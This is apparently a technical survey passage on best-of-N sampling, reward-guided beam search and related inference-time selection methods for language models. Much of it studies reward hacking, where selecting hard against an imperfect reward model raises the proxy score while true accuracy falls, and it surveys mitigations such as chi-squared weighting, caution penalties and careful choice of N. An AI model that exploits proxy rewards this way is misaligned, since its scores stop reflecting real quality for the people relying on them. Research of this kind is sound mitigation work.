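Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used the proxies to select the best of N answers, for N up to about 60,000, and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

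Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, which they computed with the standard expression that is really an upper bound. The change in gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline is slow when plotted against N. A curve that peaks at N = 19 (2 nats) returns to zero only at about N = 8,000 (8 nats), so a comparison of N = 16 with N = 64 may show only a plateau.

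Larger proxies had a higher $\alpha$ and a lower $\beta$, so the gold score peaks higher and at a larger N. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced its decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.

The weakness of the design is that it cannot detect mistakes the gold model shares with the proxies, so people might see quality decline with fewer samples. The formula is also just a good fit to small models from 2022, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a current reward model may not follow the same trends.

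### A contest between correct and incorrect answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains when the decline happens for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring wrong one. This depends on which group scores higher on average when N is small, and on which group produces the more extreme high scores when N is large.

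Assume that the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy if $\mu_c > \mu_w$. As N grows, the highest score in each group rises to about $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the group with the wider spread eventually wins, whatever its mean. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread. If both of these are reversed, accuracy dips first and recovers later. Setting the two highest scores equal gives the N at which the wrong answers catch up:

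$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

With means one point apart and $\sigma_c = 1$, the formula gives N = 7 if $\sigma_w$ is 1.5, 259 if it is 1.3 and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A small difference in spread, which an operator could easily misjudge, therefore determines whether reward hacking is an everyday problem or only a theoretical one. Yano and colleagues describe $N^*$ as a rough crossover scale, not the exact optimum.

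Even when best-of-N sampling would almost always select a correct answer with enough samples, an imperfect reward model increases the number needed. If the reward scores are normally distributed, the probability of failure falls roughly as a power of N, rather than exponentially as it does with a perfect checker.

Yano and colleagues used a public collection with 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored the answers with six reward models that ranked near the top of a reward-model benchmark. Correct answers usually had the higher mean score, but wrong answers often had the wider spread, and this combination eventually lowers accuracy as more samples are drawn. Wrong answers had the higher mean in about 11% of the problem instances they counted, and in those instances selecting by score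 reduces accuracy from the second sample on.

### What happens on GSM8K

Much of the recent evidence comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems whose answers a program can check. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 answers from three small reference models to each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. They scored the answers with OASST, an older reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and with a newer one of similar size from the Skywork series. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single answer to best-of-256.

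| Reference model | OASST | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST, the score of the selected answer kept rising with N for all three models, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy peaked at N = 1, so any selection with this reward model made it worse. For the other two, the peak lies somewhere between 1 and 256, and an N in that range gained 4.8 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama. The same reward model can thus raise the accuracy of a weak reference model and lower that of a stronger one. Replacing the reward model mattered far more than adjusting N, since Skywork improved Qwen3.5-4B even at N = 256.

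Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a steeper fall with Llama-3.2-3B and OASST. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell with two smaller Skywork models, which did worse than OASST. The newer Skywork series evidently does not prevent this decline at every size, and little can be predicted about one pairing of models from the result for another.

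### Whether a well-chosen N is enough

An operator who knows how many samples give the best quality can stop at that number. Theorists disagree about whether a different selection rule could beat best-of-N at its peak.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that it could. They assume that the reward model's squared error is small on average over the reference model's answers:

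$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\right]$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $r^*$ the true reward. They then compare best-of-N with some better model $\pi^*$. How well best-of-N can compete depends on the reference model's coverage. Huang and colleagues measure the lack of it with

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

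This is 1 if the two models are the same, and 10 if $\pi^*$ draws only from the best tenth of the reference model's answers.

If N is too small, the candidates miss the good answers, which causes a loss of roughly $C/N$. If N is too large, the reward model's errors cause most of the loss. Top-scoring answers become up to N times as likely, so errors among them can cause a loss of up to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. The best compromise is an N of around $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a total loss of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, while another rule can reduce it to about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with rewards between 0 and 1, the losses are about 0.10 for best-of-N and 0.03 for the other rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

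Their rule follows from a simple inequality. If a method multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a weight $w(y)$, the reward model's errors can cost it at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}$. The average of $w^2$ is one plus the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far a distribution has moved. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty on this divergence from the expected score, and the weights that maximise the result are

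$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lambda$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. In practice, the system draws N candidates, computes $\lambda$ from their scores and picks one at random in proportion to its weight. If three candidates score 3, 2 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the threshold is 1, and the system returns the first candidate two times out of three, the second one time out of three and the last one never. As N grows, the weight for a given score settles at a fixed value, so additional samples stop pushing the selection further into the reward model's errors.

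Sriraman and Block reach the opposite conclusion about best-of-N, although Block is an author of both papers. They measure success by the true win rate, and the reward model's quality by its pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the share of random pairs of the reference model's answers on which it disagrees with the true ordering. They prove that best-of-N with a well-tuned N is then optimal. Part of the reason is easy to derive. By the reward model's own standard, best-of-N wins $N/(N+1)$ of comparisons, and since it makes no answer more than N times as likely, at most a share $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ of the outcomes can be wrong:

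$$W \ge \frac{N}{N+1} - N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$$

With the 2% error of the landlord example, the formula guarantees a win rate of 74% at N = 6. The guarantee becomes useless at large N, and Sriraman and Block agree that reward hacking is still a danger there. Their remedy penalises a selection method only for the part of an answer's probability that exceeds M times its probability under the reference model, and its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. Making this limit a strict cap amounts to choosing at random from the top $1/M$ of the answers. In the landlord example, choosing at random from the top tenth has a true win rate of 86% for any large N, compared with 82% for best-of-N at its peak.

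The two results are compatible because they use different measures of error and success. A reward model whose squared error is small on average can still greatly overestimate a few top-scoring answers, and expected reward counts the full resulting loss. A win rate counts a terrible answer as no more than one lost comparison. Sriraman and Block use measures that match how developers train reward models and how benchmarks compare systems, but they also note that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of expected true reward. Huang and colleagues' measure seems more appropriate for applications where a rare bad answer does serious harm.

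When answers are either right or wrong, as on GSM8K, the two measures of success agree, and Huang and colleagues also find a well-tuned best-of-N to be optimal. Experiments on GSM8K therefore can't settle the dispute. Sriraman and Block offer theorems, and for practical evidence they cite Huang and colleagues' own experiments. In those experiments, the chi-squared rule prevented the decline at large N, but best-of-N at its best N mostly reached a higher accuracy or needed fewer samples. Yu and colleagues interpret those results the same way and call the rule too conservative. For now, the rule's practical use is to protect against that decline when operators can't find the best N.

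### Selecting less greedily

Soft best-of-N, which Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, also replaces the maximum with a random choice. It draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature. For scores of 3, 2 and 0 and $T = 1$, the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. A very low temperature gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very high one gives a nearly uniform random choice. As N grows, the method approaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, where $T$ is the strength of the penalty. Soft selection sometimes avoids a top candidate whose score is too high by mistake, but it also sometimes passes over a top candidate that really is the best.

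That leaves the choice of $T$. HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), sets either $T$ or N using a validation set on which the true rewards are known. For best-of-N, let $\rho(u)$ be the average true reward of answers whose score lies at percentile $u$, from 0 to 1. The expected true reward is then $\int_0^1 \rho(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$, and at its peak the derivative with respect to N is zero:

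$$\int_0^1 \rho(u)\left(\frac{1}{N} + \log u\right) N u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

HedgeTune searches for the N that solves this equation. In the landlord example, $\rho$ rises up to the 99th percentile and then falls sharply, and the solution is close to N = 10. The procedure needs the true reward of every sampled answer in the validation set, which is easy to obtain for arithmetic but not for letters. Yu and colleagues say that Khalaf and colleagues' softer rules improve little on ordinary best-of-N, and suspect this is because best-of-N already keeps the KL divergence low unless N is very large.

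QAlign, from *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), gives up on picking from a fixed set of candidates. It starts from one complete answer, chooses a random position in it, keeps the text before that position and has the reference model write a new ending. It then moves from the old answer $y$ to the new one $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(\hat r(y') - \hat r(y))/\beta}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right)$$

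where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. With $\beta = 1$, QAlign always accepts a better-scoring answer of the same length and accepts one that scores a point lower 37% of the time. After many repetitions, the answers follow the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. More computation brings the system closer to this fixed target, whereas in best-of-N it moves the target towards ever higher scores. An unsuitable $\beta$ or a badly wrong reward model still gives a bad target. Faria and Smith report that QAlign beat best-of-N and majority voting on mathematics problems and, with a reward model trained on general preferences, on tests that also covered instruction following and truthfulness. The steps have to run one after another, because each new ending depends on the answer before it.

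### Discounting unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, still chooses the highest-scoring answer, but first lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the reference model's usual output, because reward models are least reliable on those answers.

1. The reward model's early layers turn each question and answer into a vector of internal features. These layers stay frozen.
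2. Before deployment, Yu and colleagues train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce these features on answers that the reference model wrote to ordinary prompts. This requires prompts but no human labels.
3. At inference, the system measures how far the predictor's output lies from the real features. A large error suggests an answer unlike those in the training set.
4. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the candidate with the highest result.

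Computing the penalty for a candidate takes about as much work as scoring it. On GSM8K, with Llama-3.2-3B and OASST, accuracy with the penalty peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. Without the penalty, it peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5%. Yu and colleagues report that the new peak is, in relative terms, 4.2% above the old peak and 15.5% above the old final value, which is 3.3 and 11.1 percentage points. Accuracy with the penalty still fell 1.5 points from its peak, so the penalty reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

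In the ablations, a predictor trained to reproduce the features of a randomly initialised network was of little use, reaching at best 74.9% for N = 512. Larger predictors reproduced the real features more accurately than small ones but did slightly worse, peaking at about 80% against 82%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a very good predictor also succeeding on unusual answers, so that it no longer flags them.

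Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on BIG-Bench Hard. There, at N = 512, choosing the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combined score and 1.7% for the reward model alone. In the example they discuss, the reward model gave a higher score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while caution selected a short, correct one that followed it. Some of the gain probably comes from filtering out badly formatted answers. The same preference for familiar answers could do harm on open-ended requests, where the best answer may be an unusual one, but these experiments don't test that.

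### Choosing N when the score keeps rising

The reward model's score for the selected answer rises with N whether or not quality does, so an operator needs some evidence of true reward to choose N. Testing each value of N on live users would be slow and could expose them to bad answers. Schweisthal and colleagues' method, BoN-DR, estimates the results of such tests from ordinary logs, which record one answer per prompt and one observed outcome, such as a correct solution or a user's approval.

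The operator reweights the logged outcomes. If an answer's score is at percentile $u$, its outcome gets a weight of about $Nu^{N-1}$, the factor by which best-of-N changes the answer's probability. To find $u$, the operator samples more answers to the same prompt and scores them, which requires neither labels nor access to the model's token probabilities. The same extra answers can be used for every $N$.

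Reweighting alone is very noisy at large N, because few logged answers have a high enough rank to count. On GSM8K with 3,973 logged prompts, the weights at N = 256 left the equivalent of about 25. BoN-DR therefore adds a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts the outcome of any answer, and uses the logs to correct its mistakes:

$$\hat V_N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat m_N(x_i) + w_N(y_i)\,\big(o_i - \hat\mu(x_i, y_i)\big)\Big]$$

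Here $\hat m_N(x_i)$ is the average predicted outcome of the answer that best-of-N would select for prompt $x_i$, $o_i$ is the outcome of the logged answer $y_i$, and $w_N$ is its weight. The correction and the noise are small when the predictions are good, and the correction removes the bias when they are poor. The confidence intervals at N = 256 were 1.7 to 5.5 times narrower than with reweighting alone.

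Picking the N with the highest estimate is risky because the estimates are noisy. For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, where N = 1 is best, this rule led to a harmful N in 73% of repeated trials and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Schweisthal and colleagues also propose a safer rule, which compares lower confidence bounds on the improvement over a single answer and stays at N = 1 unless a bound is positive. This reduced harmful choices to 14% of trials and the average loss to 0.2 points.

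The nominal 5% cap on harmful choices is guaranteed only as the number of logged prompts approaches infinity, and the 14% rate of harmful choices shows that nearly 4,000 prompts were not enough. At N = 256, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the models. Applying the safer rule to the noisier estimates from reweighting alone reduced harmful choices to 1%, but it also reduced the gains where selection works. With Gemma and Skywork, the gain was 16.2 points, compared with 20.6 for BoN-DR and 23.7 for always using N = 256.

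When no outcomes are available, Yano and colleagues suggest a stopping rule that uses only the scores for the current prompt. After at least 32 samples, the system fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the lower one has the wider spread, the system computes $N^*$ from the formula above and stops once it has drawn that many samples. With the reward model that showed the most reward hacking, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where accuracy declined and used far fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on the other datasets. The rule is weak because it assumes that the higher-scoring group is correct. If the reward model prefers wrong answers on average, the rule can stop sampling just before accuracy would have recovered, and the system cannot detect this mistake from the scores alone.

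## Beam search: selecting among unfinished answers

Best-of-N finishes every candidate, even one that goes wrong in its first sentence. Beam search drops weak candidates early and uses the computation this saves to generate more continuations of the strong ones.

### Likely texts and good texts

Classical beam search, long used in machine translation, looks for the text to which the model assigns the highest probability. At each step, it extends the W most probable unfinished texts with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the W most probable results. This can find a more probable text than choosing the most probable next token each time. Suppose two possible first tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their best continuations have probabilities of 30% and 90%. Choosing the more probable first token leads to a text with a probability of 18%, while a search that keeps both tokens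 finds one with a probability of 36%.

But likely text is not always good. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of search on models that already followed instructions and saw no obvious improvement over ordinary sampling. They suspect that the models' probabilities do not match human preferences well enough.

Reward-guided beam search ranks unfinished answers with a prefix scorer, a model that scores each one, usually by predicting the reward of its completion. From here on, "beam search" means reward-guided beam search.

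### The algorithm on a small tree

The system needs three numbers: W, the number of unfinished answers (beams) it keeps; K, the number of continuations it tries for each; and M, the number of tokens in a block.

1. The reference model writes WK openings of M tokens each.
2. The prefix scorer scores them, and the system keeps the best W.
3. The reference model writes K different continuations of M tokens for each of the W beams, which again gives WK candidates.
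4. The system keeps the best W of these, whichever beams they come from. A finished answer stays in the competition unchanged.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until all W beams are complete, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Here is the message to the landlord with W = 2, K = 2, one sentence per block and invented scores:

| Round | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: "The heating broke on Monday." (0.7) B: "I hope you are well." (0.6) C: "This is my last warning." (0.2) D: "You never fix anything." (0.1) | A, B |
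| 2 | A1: "Could you send someone this week?" (0.8) A2: "I am at home every morning." (0.7) B1: "The heating has broken." (0.65) B2: "The weather is lovely." (0.3) | A1, A2 |
| 3 | A1a: "Thank you." (0.85) A1b: "Otherwise I will stop paying rent." (0.4) A2a: "Could a plumber come tomorrow?" (0.95) A2b: "It is cold." (0.5) | A2a |

The winning message ranked second after round 2. With W = 1, the system would have dropped it and returned A1a. Round 2 also removed every message that opens with a greeting, and no later round can bring one back, even if the scorer was wrong.

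Three rounds of four sentences make twelve sentences, the same number as in four complete messages of three sentences each. In general, beam search generates about as many tokens as best-of-N with N = WK, and Zhou and colleagues matched the two methods this way in their experiments.

Setting W = 1 gives blockwise best-of-K, which draws K continuations of one block each, keeps the best one and continues from it. If the block is also as long as the whole answer, the system returns the best of K complete answers, which is best-of-N with N = K. Zhou and colleagues point out that, at the other extreme, using one-token blocks with every token in the vocabulary as a continuation gives the classical token-by-token search, though with a different score.

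### Selecting several times

Selecting after each block can raise the reward more than selecting once among complete answers. Suppose an answer has four blocks whose contributions to the reward are independent, follow the same normal distribution and add up to the total. Best-of-4 on complete answers raises the expected reward by 1.03 standard deviations of the total. Blockwise best-of-4 raises each block's expected contribution by 1.03 standard deviations of that contribution. Each block's standard deviation is half that of the total, so the four gains add up to 2.06 standard deviations of the total. Best-of-N needs about 31 complete answers to match this. The calculation overstates the gain from blockwise selection because it assumes that the scorer measures each block's contribution exactly and that early choices don't limit later ones.

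The KL divergence grows with the number of selections too. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extend the bound for best-of-N by multiplying it by the number of blocks:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)\mathbb{E}\left\lceil \frac{\ell}{M} \right\rceil$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer in tokens and the brackets round up. In the example with four blocks, the bound is 2.55 nats, against 2.47 for best-of-31. So the blockwise method reaches the same reward with far fewer tokens, but it moves about as far from the reference model.

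For an answer of 256 tokens in blocks of 32, K = 4 already allows a divergence of up to 5.1 nats. Best-of-4 can make an answer at most four times as likely, whereas eight rounds of choosing among four blocks can make it up to $4^8$, or 65,536, times as likely. If the scorer has a systematic fault, that fault can affect the choice in every round. Mudgal and colleagues restrict their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats because they see clear signs of overfitting beyond that.

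### Why an ordinary reward model misjudges half an answer

Developers train ordinary reward models on complete answers, so these models may give the first half of a correct solution to a mathematics problem a low score because it lacks a result. Beam search also needs a prediction of how good the finished answer will be, rather than a rating of the text so far. In a message asking for a heating repair, for example, the opening "I hope you are well" does nothing to get the repair done, but many good messages begin that way.

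Two papers from October 2024, which share two authors, differ on how serious the problem is. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, scored answers a third of the way through and found little correlation between these scores and the final ones, even when the cut fell at the end of a meaningful segment. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, report a substantial correlation. In their main illustration, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,000 answers to one prompt, and a reward model based on Mistral-7B scored each answer after 256 tokens and again at the end.

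The two findings may both be right. A third of a 384-token answer is only 128 tokens, half as much text as Sun and colleagues' model was given. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) found that the correlation rises steadily from block to block, which fits this explanation. The reward models also differ, and the methods use the scores differently. A rough ranking is enough to drop the worst half of a thousand candidates, but not to pick the best of four.

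### How to train a prefix scorer

The ideal prefix scorer would give an unfinished answer the average reward of all the complete answers that the reference model might make of it:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\, r(x, y) \mid y_{\le t}\,\right]$$

An opening has a value of 0.6 if the reference model turns it into an answer with reward 1 in 60% of cases and reward 0 in the rest. Computing this value directly would mean completing every opening many times, so developers train a network $V_\theta$ to predict it.

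**Regression on final rewards.** FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, is the simplest way. The reference model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the prediction for every prefix of an answer towards that answer's final reward:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\right)^2$$

Predicting the mean minimizes the average squared error, so the network learns the expected reward. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this training converges to a stationary point of the ideal objective, provided that the reference model generated the training answers. The weakness of this method is that its training targets are noisy. A long prefix rarely occurs twice in the data, so the network trains on a single outcome for it, which depends heavily on how the rest of the answer happened to turn out.

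**The Bellman target.** CD-Q, Mudgal and colleagues' own method, uses the fact that the value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions. For an unfinished answer, the target is

$$v_t = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\, V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}, z)$$

and for a finished one it is the reward itself. If the next token is "please" with probability 70% and "now" with probability 30%, and the network currently values these extensions at 0.8 and 0.2, the target for the prefix is 0.62. Training treats this number as fixed while it adjusts the prediction. The knowledge of which endings are good thus spreads backwards from the final tokens. The training texts can come from anywhere, because the formula itself supplies the reference model's probabilities, but someone has to run that model to obtain them. The targets are less noisy than single outcomes. On the other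 hand, they contain the network's own errors.

**The log-probability ratio.** Zhou and colleagues avoid training a scorer at all. They take two versions of a small language model, one before and one after tuning on human preferences, and score an unfinished answer by

$$\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_{\le t} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{untuned}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)$$

The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for a piece of text and the original model's, so a sentence that tuning has made four times as likely scores $\log 4$, or 1.39. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the tuned model's probability for an answer is the original model's multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and a constant, so the logarithm of the ratio recovers the reward. The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate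 reward model. Because log-probabilities add up token by token, the score can be computed at any point in the answer, and Zhou and colleagues show that for an ideally tuned model it equals the value of the prefix up to a constant and a scale factor. That value assumes that the tuned small model would finish the answer, but in practice the large reference model does, so the score is only an approximate forecast.

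**Step labels.** A process reward model scores the individual steps of a reasoning chain. Its training labels can come from people who read solutions line by line and mark each step right or wrong, as in the 2023 work of Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. *Math-Shepherd* instead has a language model finish the solution several times from each step and uses the share of correct results as the label. This share estimates the value defined above. The human labels show only whether a step is valid, and a valid step may not help reach the answer. With either kind of label, it makes sense to end a block where a step ends.

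### Guidance at every token

The system can also apply a prefix scorer at every token. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each possible next token by $e^{\lambda V}$, where V is the value of the text with that token added and $\lambda$ sets the strength, then rescales the results to sum to one and samples from them. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a token-by-token version of the KL-penalised objective. ARGS (2024) uses an ordinary reward model as the scorer, so it needs no extra training but shares that model's weakness on unfinished text. GenARM trains a language model as the reward model, which scores every possible next token in one pass. All these methods run a second model at every token, whereas beam search runs it once per block.

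### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues first published their experiments in 2023, and later work followed their pattern. The reference model and the prefix scorers were versions of PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model now long out of date. A separate, much larger PaLM 2 model judged the win rates for helpfulness and summaries.

The first experiment used the length of the answer as the reward. Length is not a useful goal, but it can be measured exactly, so reward hacking cannot occur. Blockwise selection with CD-Q and K = 6 reached about the same average length and KL divergence as best-of-50. This fits well with the simple model above, which predicts a gain of 2.19 standard deviations for K = 6 if there are three blocks, and 2.25 for best-of-50. Blockwise selection did clearly worse with FUDGE as the scorer. When Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the length of finished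 answers, FUDGE's predictions were much noisier.

The advantage over best-of-N disappeared when the reward was human preference. On conversations where the aim was to be helpful and harmless, both blockwise scorers improved the win rate substantially, but neither matched best-of-N at the same KL divergence. Token-by-token guidance hardly improved the win rate. On summaries of Reddit posts, Mudgal and colleagues tested only CD-Q, which beat IPO, a training method related to DPO, but fell short of best-of-N.

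This may be because the prefix scorers, CD-Q and FUDGE, are less accurate than the reward model, even on complete text. Mudgal and colleagues took pairs of finished answers from the helpfulness data and counted how often each scorer gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. On test data, the reward model did so for 70.9% of pairs, CD-Q for 63.1% and FUDGE for 62.9%. Guessing gives 50%, so the prefix scorers lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over chance. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noisy training data. The often-quoted reduction of up to ten times in K comes from a much easier task, predicting length.

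They also varied block size on the helpfulness data. Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same divergence. They tested no blocks longer than 32 tokens because the saving over best-of-N shrinks as blocks grow. Longer blocks improve the quality of the scores but allow fewer selections, so an operator has to balance the two.

Three experiments concern flexibility. Mudgal and colleagues first combined a helpfulness scorer with a length scorer and changed the weights between requests. Selecting for helpfulness alone had made the answers longer. Adding a length penalty prevented this but gave up part of the gain in win rate. Next, they moved the CD-Q scorers to larger PaLM 2 models without retraining. The blockwise method performed about as well as best-of-N on these models, even on the helpfulness task, where it had fallen short with the original model. Finally, they applied the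 helpfulness scorer to a model already trained with DPO. At K = 8, the combination had moved about 5 nats from the original model, half through DPO and half through selection. It gave a slightly better trade-off than selection alone, which needed K = 32 to move equally far.

The last experiment held throughput fixed by comparing blockwise selection with a DPO model that returns the best of K complete answers, since both write K texts in parallel. With length as the reward, CD-Q on the untuned model beat best-of-K on the DPO model at K = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with K. On the helpfulness data, Mudgal and colleagues applied both blockwise selection and best-of-4 to the DPO model, and the two methods performed equally well.

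### Small models as guides for large ones

In their first tests, Zhou and colleagues used a tuned and an untuned copy of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters each, to guide models of up to 8 billion parameters. They scored the results with a separate reward model, which had also produced the training preferences. With W = 4, K = 4 and blocks of five tokens, beam search beat best-of-16 on positive film reviews and on summaries. It also beat the other inference-time methods on summaries, but on film reviews a method that applies the ratio at every token did better, perhaps because that task mostly requires changing words such as "hate" to "love".

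With the total held at 16 candidates per round, the best split between beams and continuations depended on the task. A single beam with 16 continuations was best for film reviews, while eight beams with two continuations each were best for summaries. For summaries, blocks of intermediate length also beat both very short and long ones. The best split probably differed because the tone of a review is obvious after a few words, so the score can be trusted early, while the merits of a summary emerge late, so it helps to keep several drafts open.

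AlpacaEval 2.0 was a harder test. Its judge, GPT-4-Turbo, compares each answer to 805 instructions with one of its own, and the benchmark corrects the win rate for the judge's bias toward long answers. Guidance from a pair of public 7-billion-parameter models raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%, although the tuned model in the pair wins only about 10% of comparisons itself. The method doesn't need the large model's probabilities, and the large and small models may use different vocabularies, because the small ones can tokenize the text themselves. Zhou and colleagues could reach gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct only through OpenAI's API, which processed the whole text again for every block, so they used blocks of 100 tokens for that model.

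Best-of-N gained less in these tests, but it had to select answers using the same weak ratio. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, therefore compared the ratio with a FUDGE-style trained scorer. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Beam search used W = 2, K = 2 and blocks of 30 tokens, so there were four candidates to choose from in every column except the first.

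| Reference model | One answer | Best-of-4, trained scorer | Beam search, ratio | Beam search, trained scorer | Trained scorer for blocks, ratio for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.9 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.5 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.6 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 33.8 |

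Beam search beat best-of-4 for all four models, by 0.6 to 5.4 points with the trained scorer and by 0.8 to 2.7 points with a second set of scorers. The smaller differences could be chance, since a win rate from 805 prompts is uncertain by more than a point. Best-of-4 also used the prefix scorer to select answers. Because its answers were complete, it could have used the full reward model from which that scorer had learned, which would have been a fairer test of best-of-N.

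The last column shows integrated value guidance, which uses each scorer where it works best, the ratio to adjust the probability of every token and the trained scorer to select among blocks. This helped three of the four models in the table, but only two of the four with the second set of scorers. Reversing the roles can make answers much worse. When the trained scorer adjusted individual tokens of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average score from an independent reward model fell from 2.05 to −8.01. Even where the combination helps, it runs two additional models at every token, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest that beam search alone may be more efficient.

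### TreeBoN and speculative rejection

TreeBoN is beam search that uses a weighted form of the log-probability ratio as its score. Qiu and colleagues illustrate it with a question about whether people caught unicorns easily in medieval times. The reference model writes eight openings, the system keeps two, and each of those gets four continuations, which makes eight candidates again. Early on, the system discards the two openings that accept the premise, and it keeps the ones that explain that unicorns are mythical.

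At equal computation, TreeBoN won 65% of comparisons with best-of-N on TutorEval, a set of questions about science textbooks, 63% on AlpacaFarm and about 60% on two other preference datasets. With 6.3% of the computation, it won 55%. The last samples add little when N is large, which makes the 55% less surprising.

Speculative rejection also drops weak candidates early, but it never branches. Best-of-N leaves most of a chip's memory empty at first, because the KV cache grows with every token. Sun and colleagues use that space to start with more candidates.

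1. The reference model starts as many answers as the memory will hold for a short time, for example 5,000.
2. When the memory is nearly full, an ordinary reward model scores all the unfinished answers.
3. The system stops a fixed fraction of them, those with the lowest scores, and continues the rest until the memory fills up again.
4. It sets finished answers aside and returns the one with the highest score at the end.

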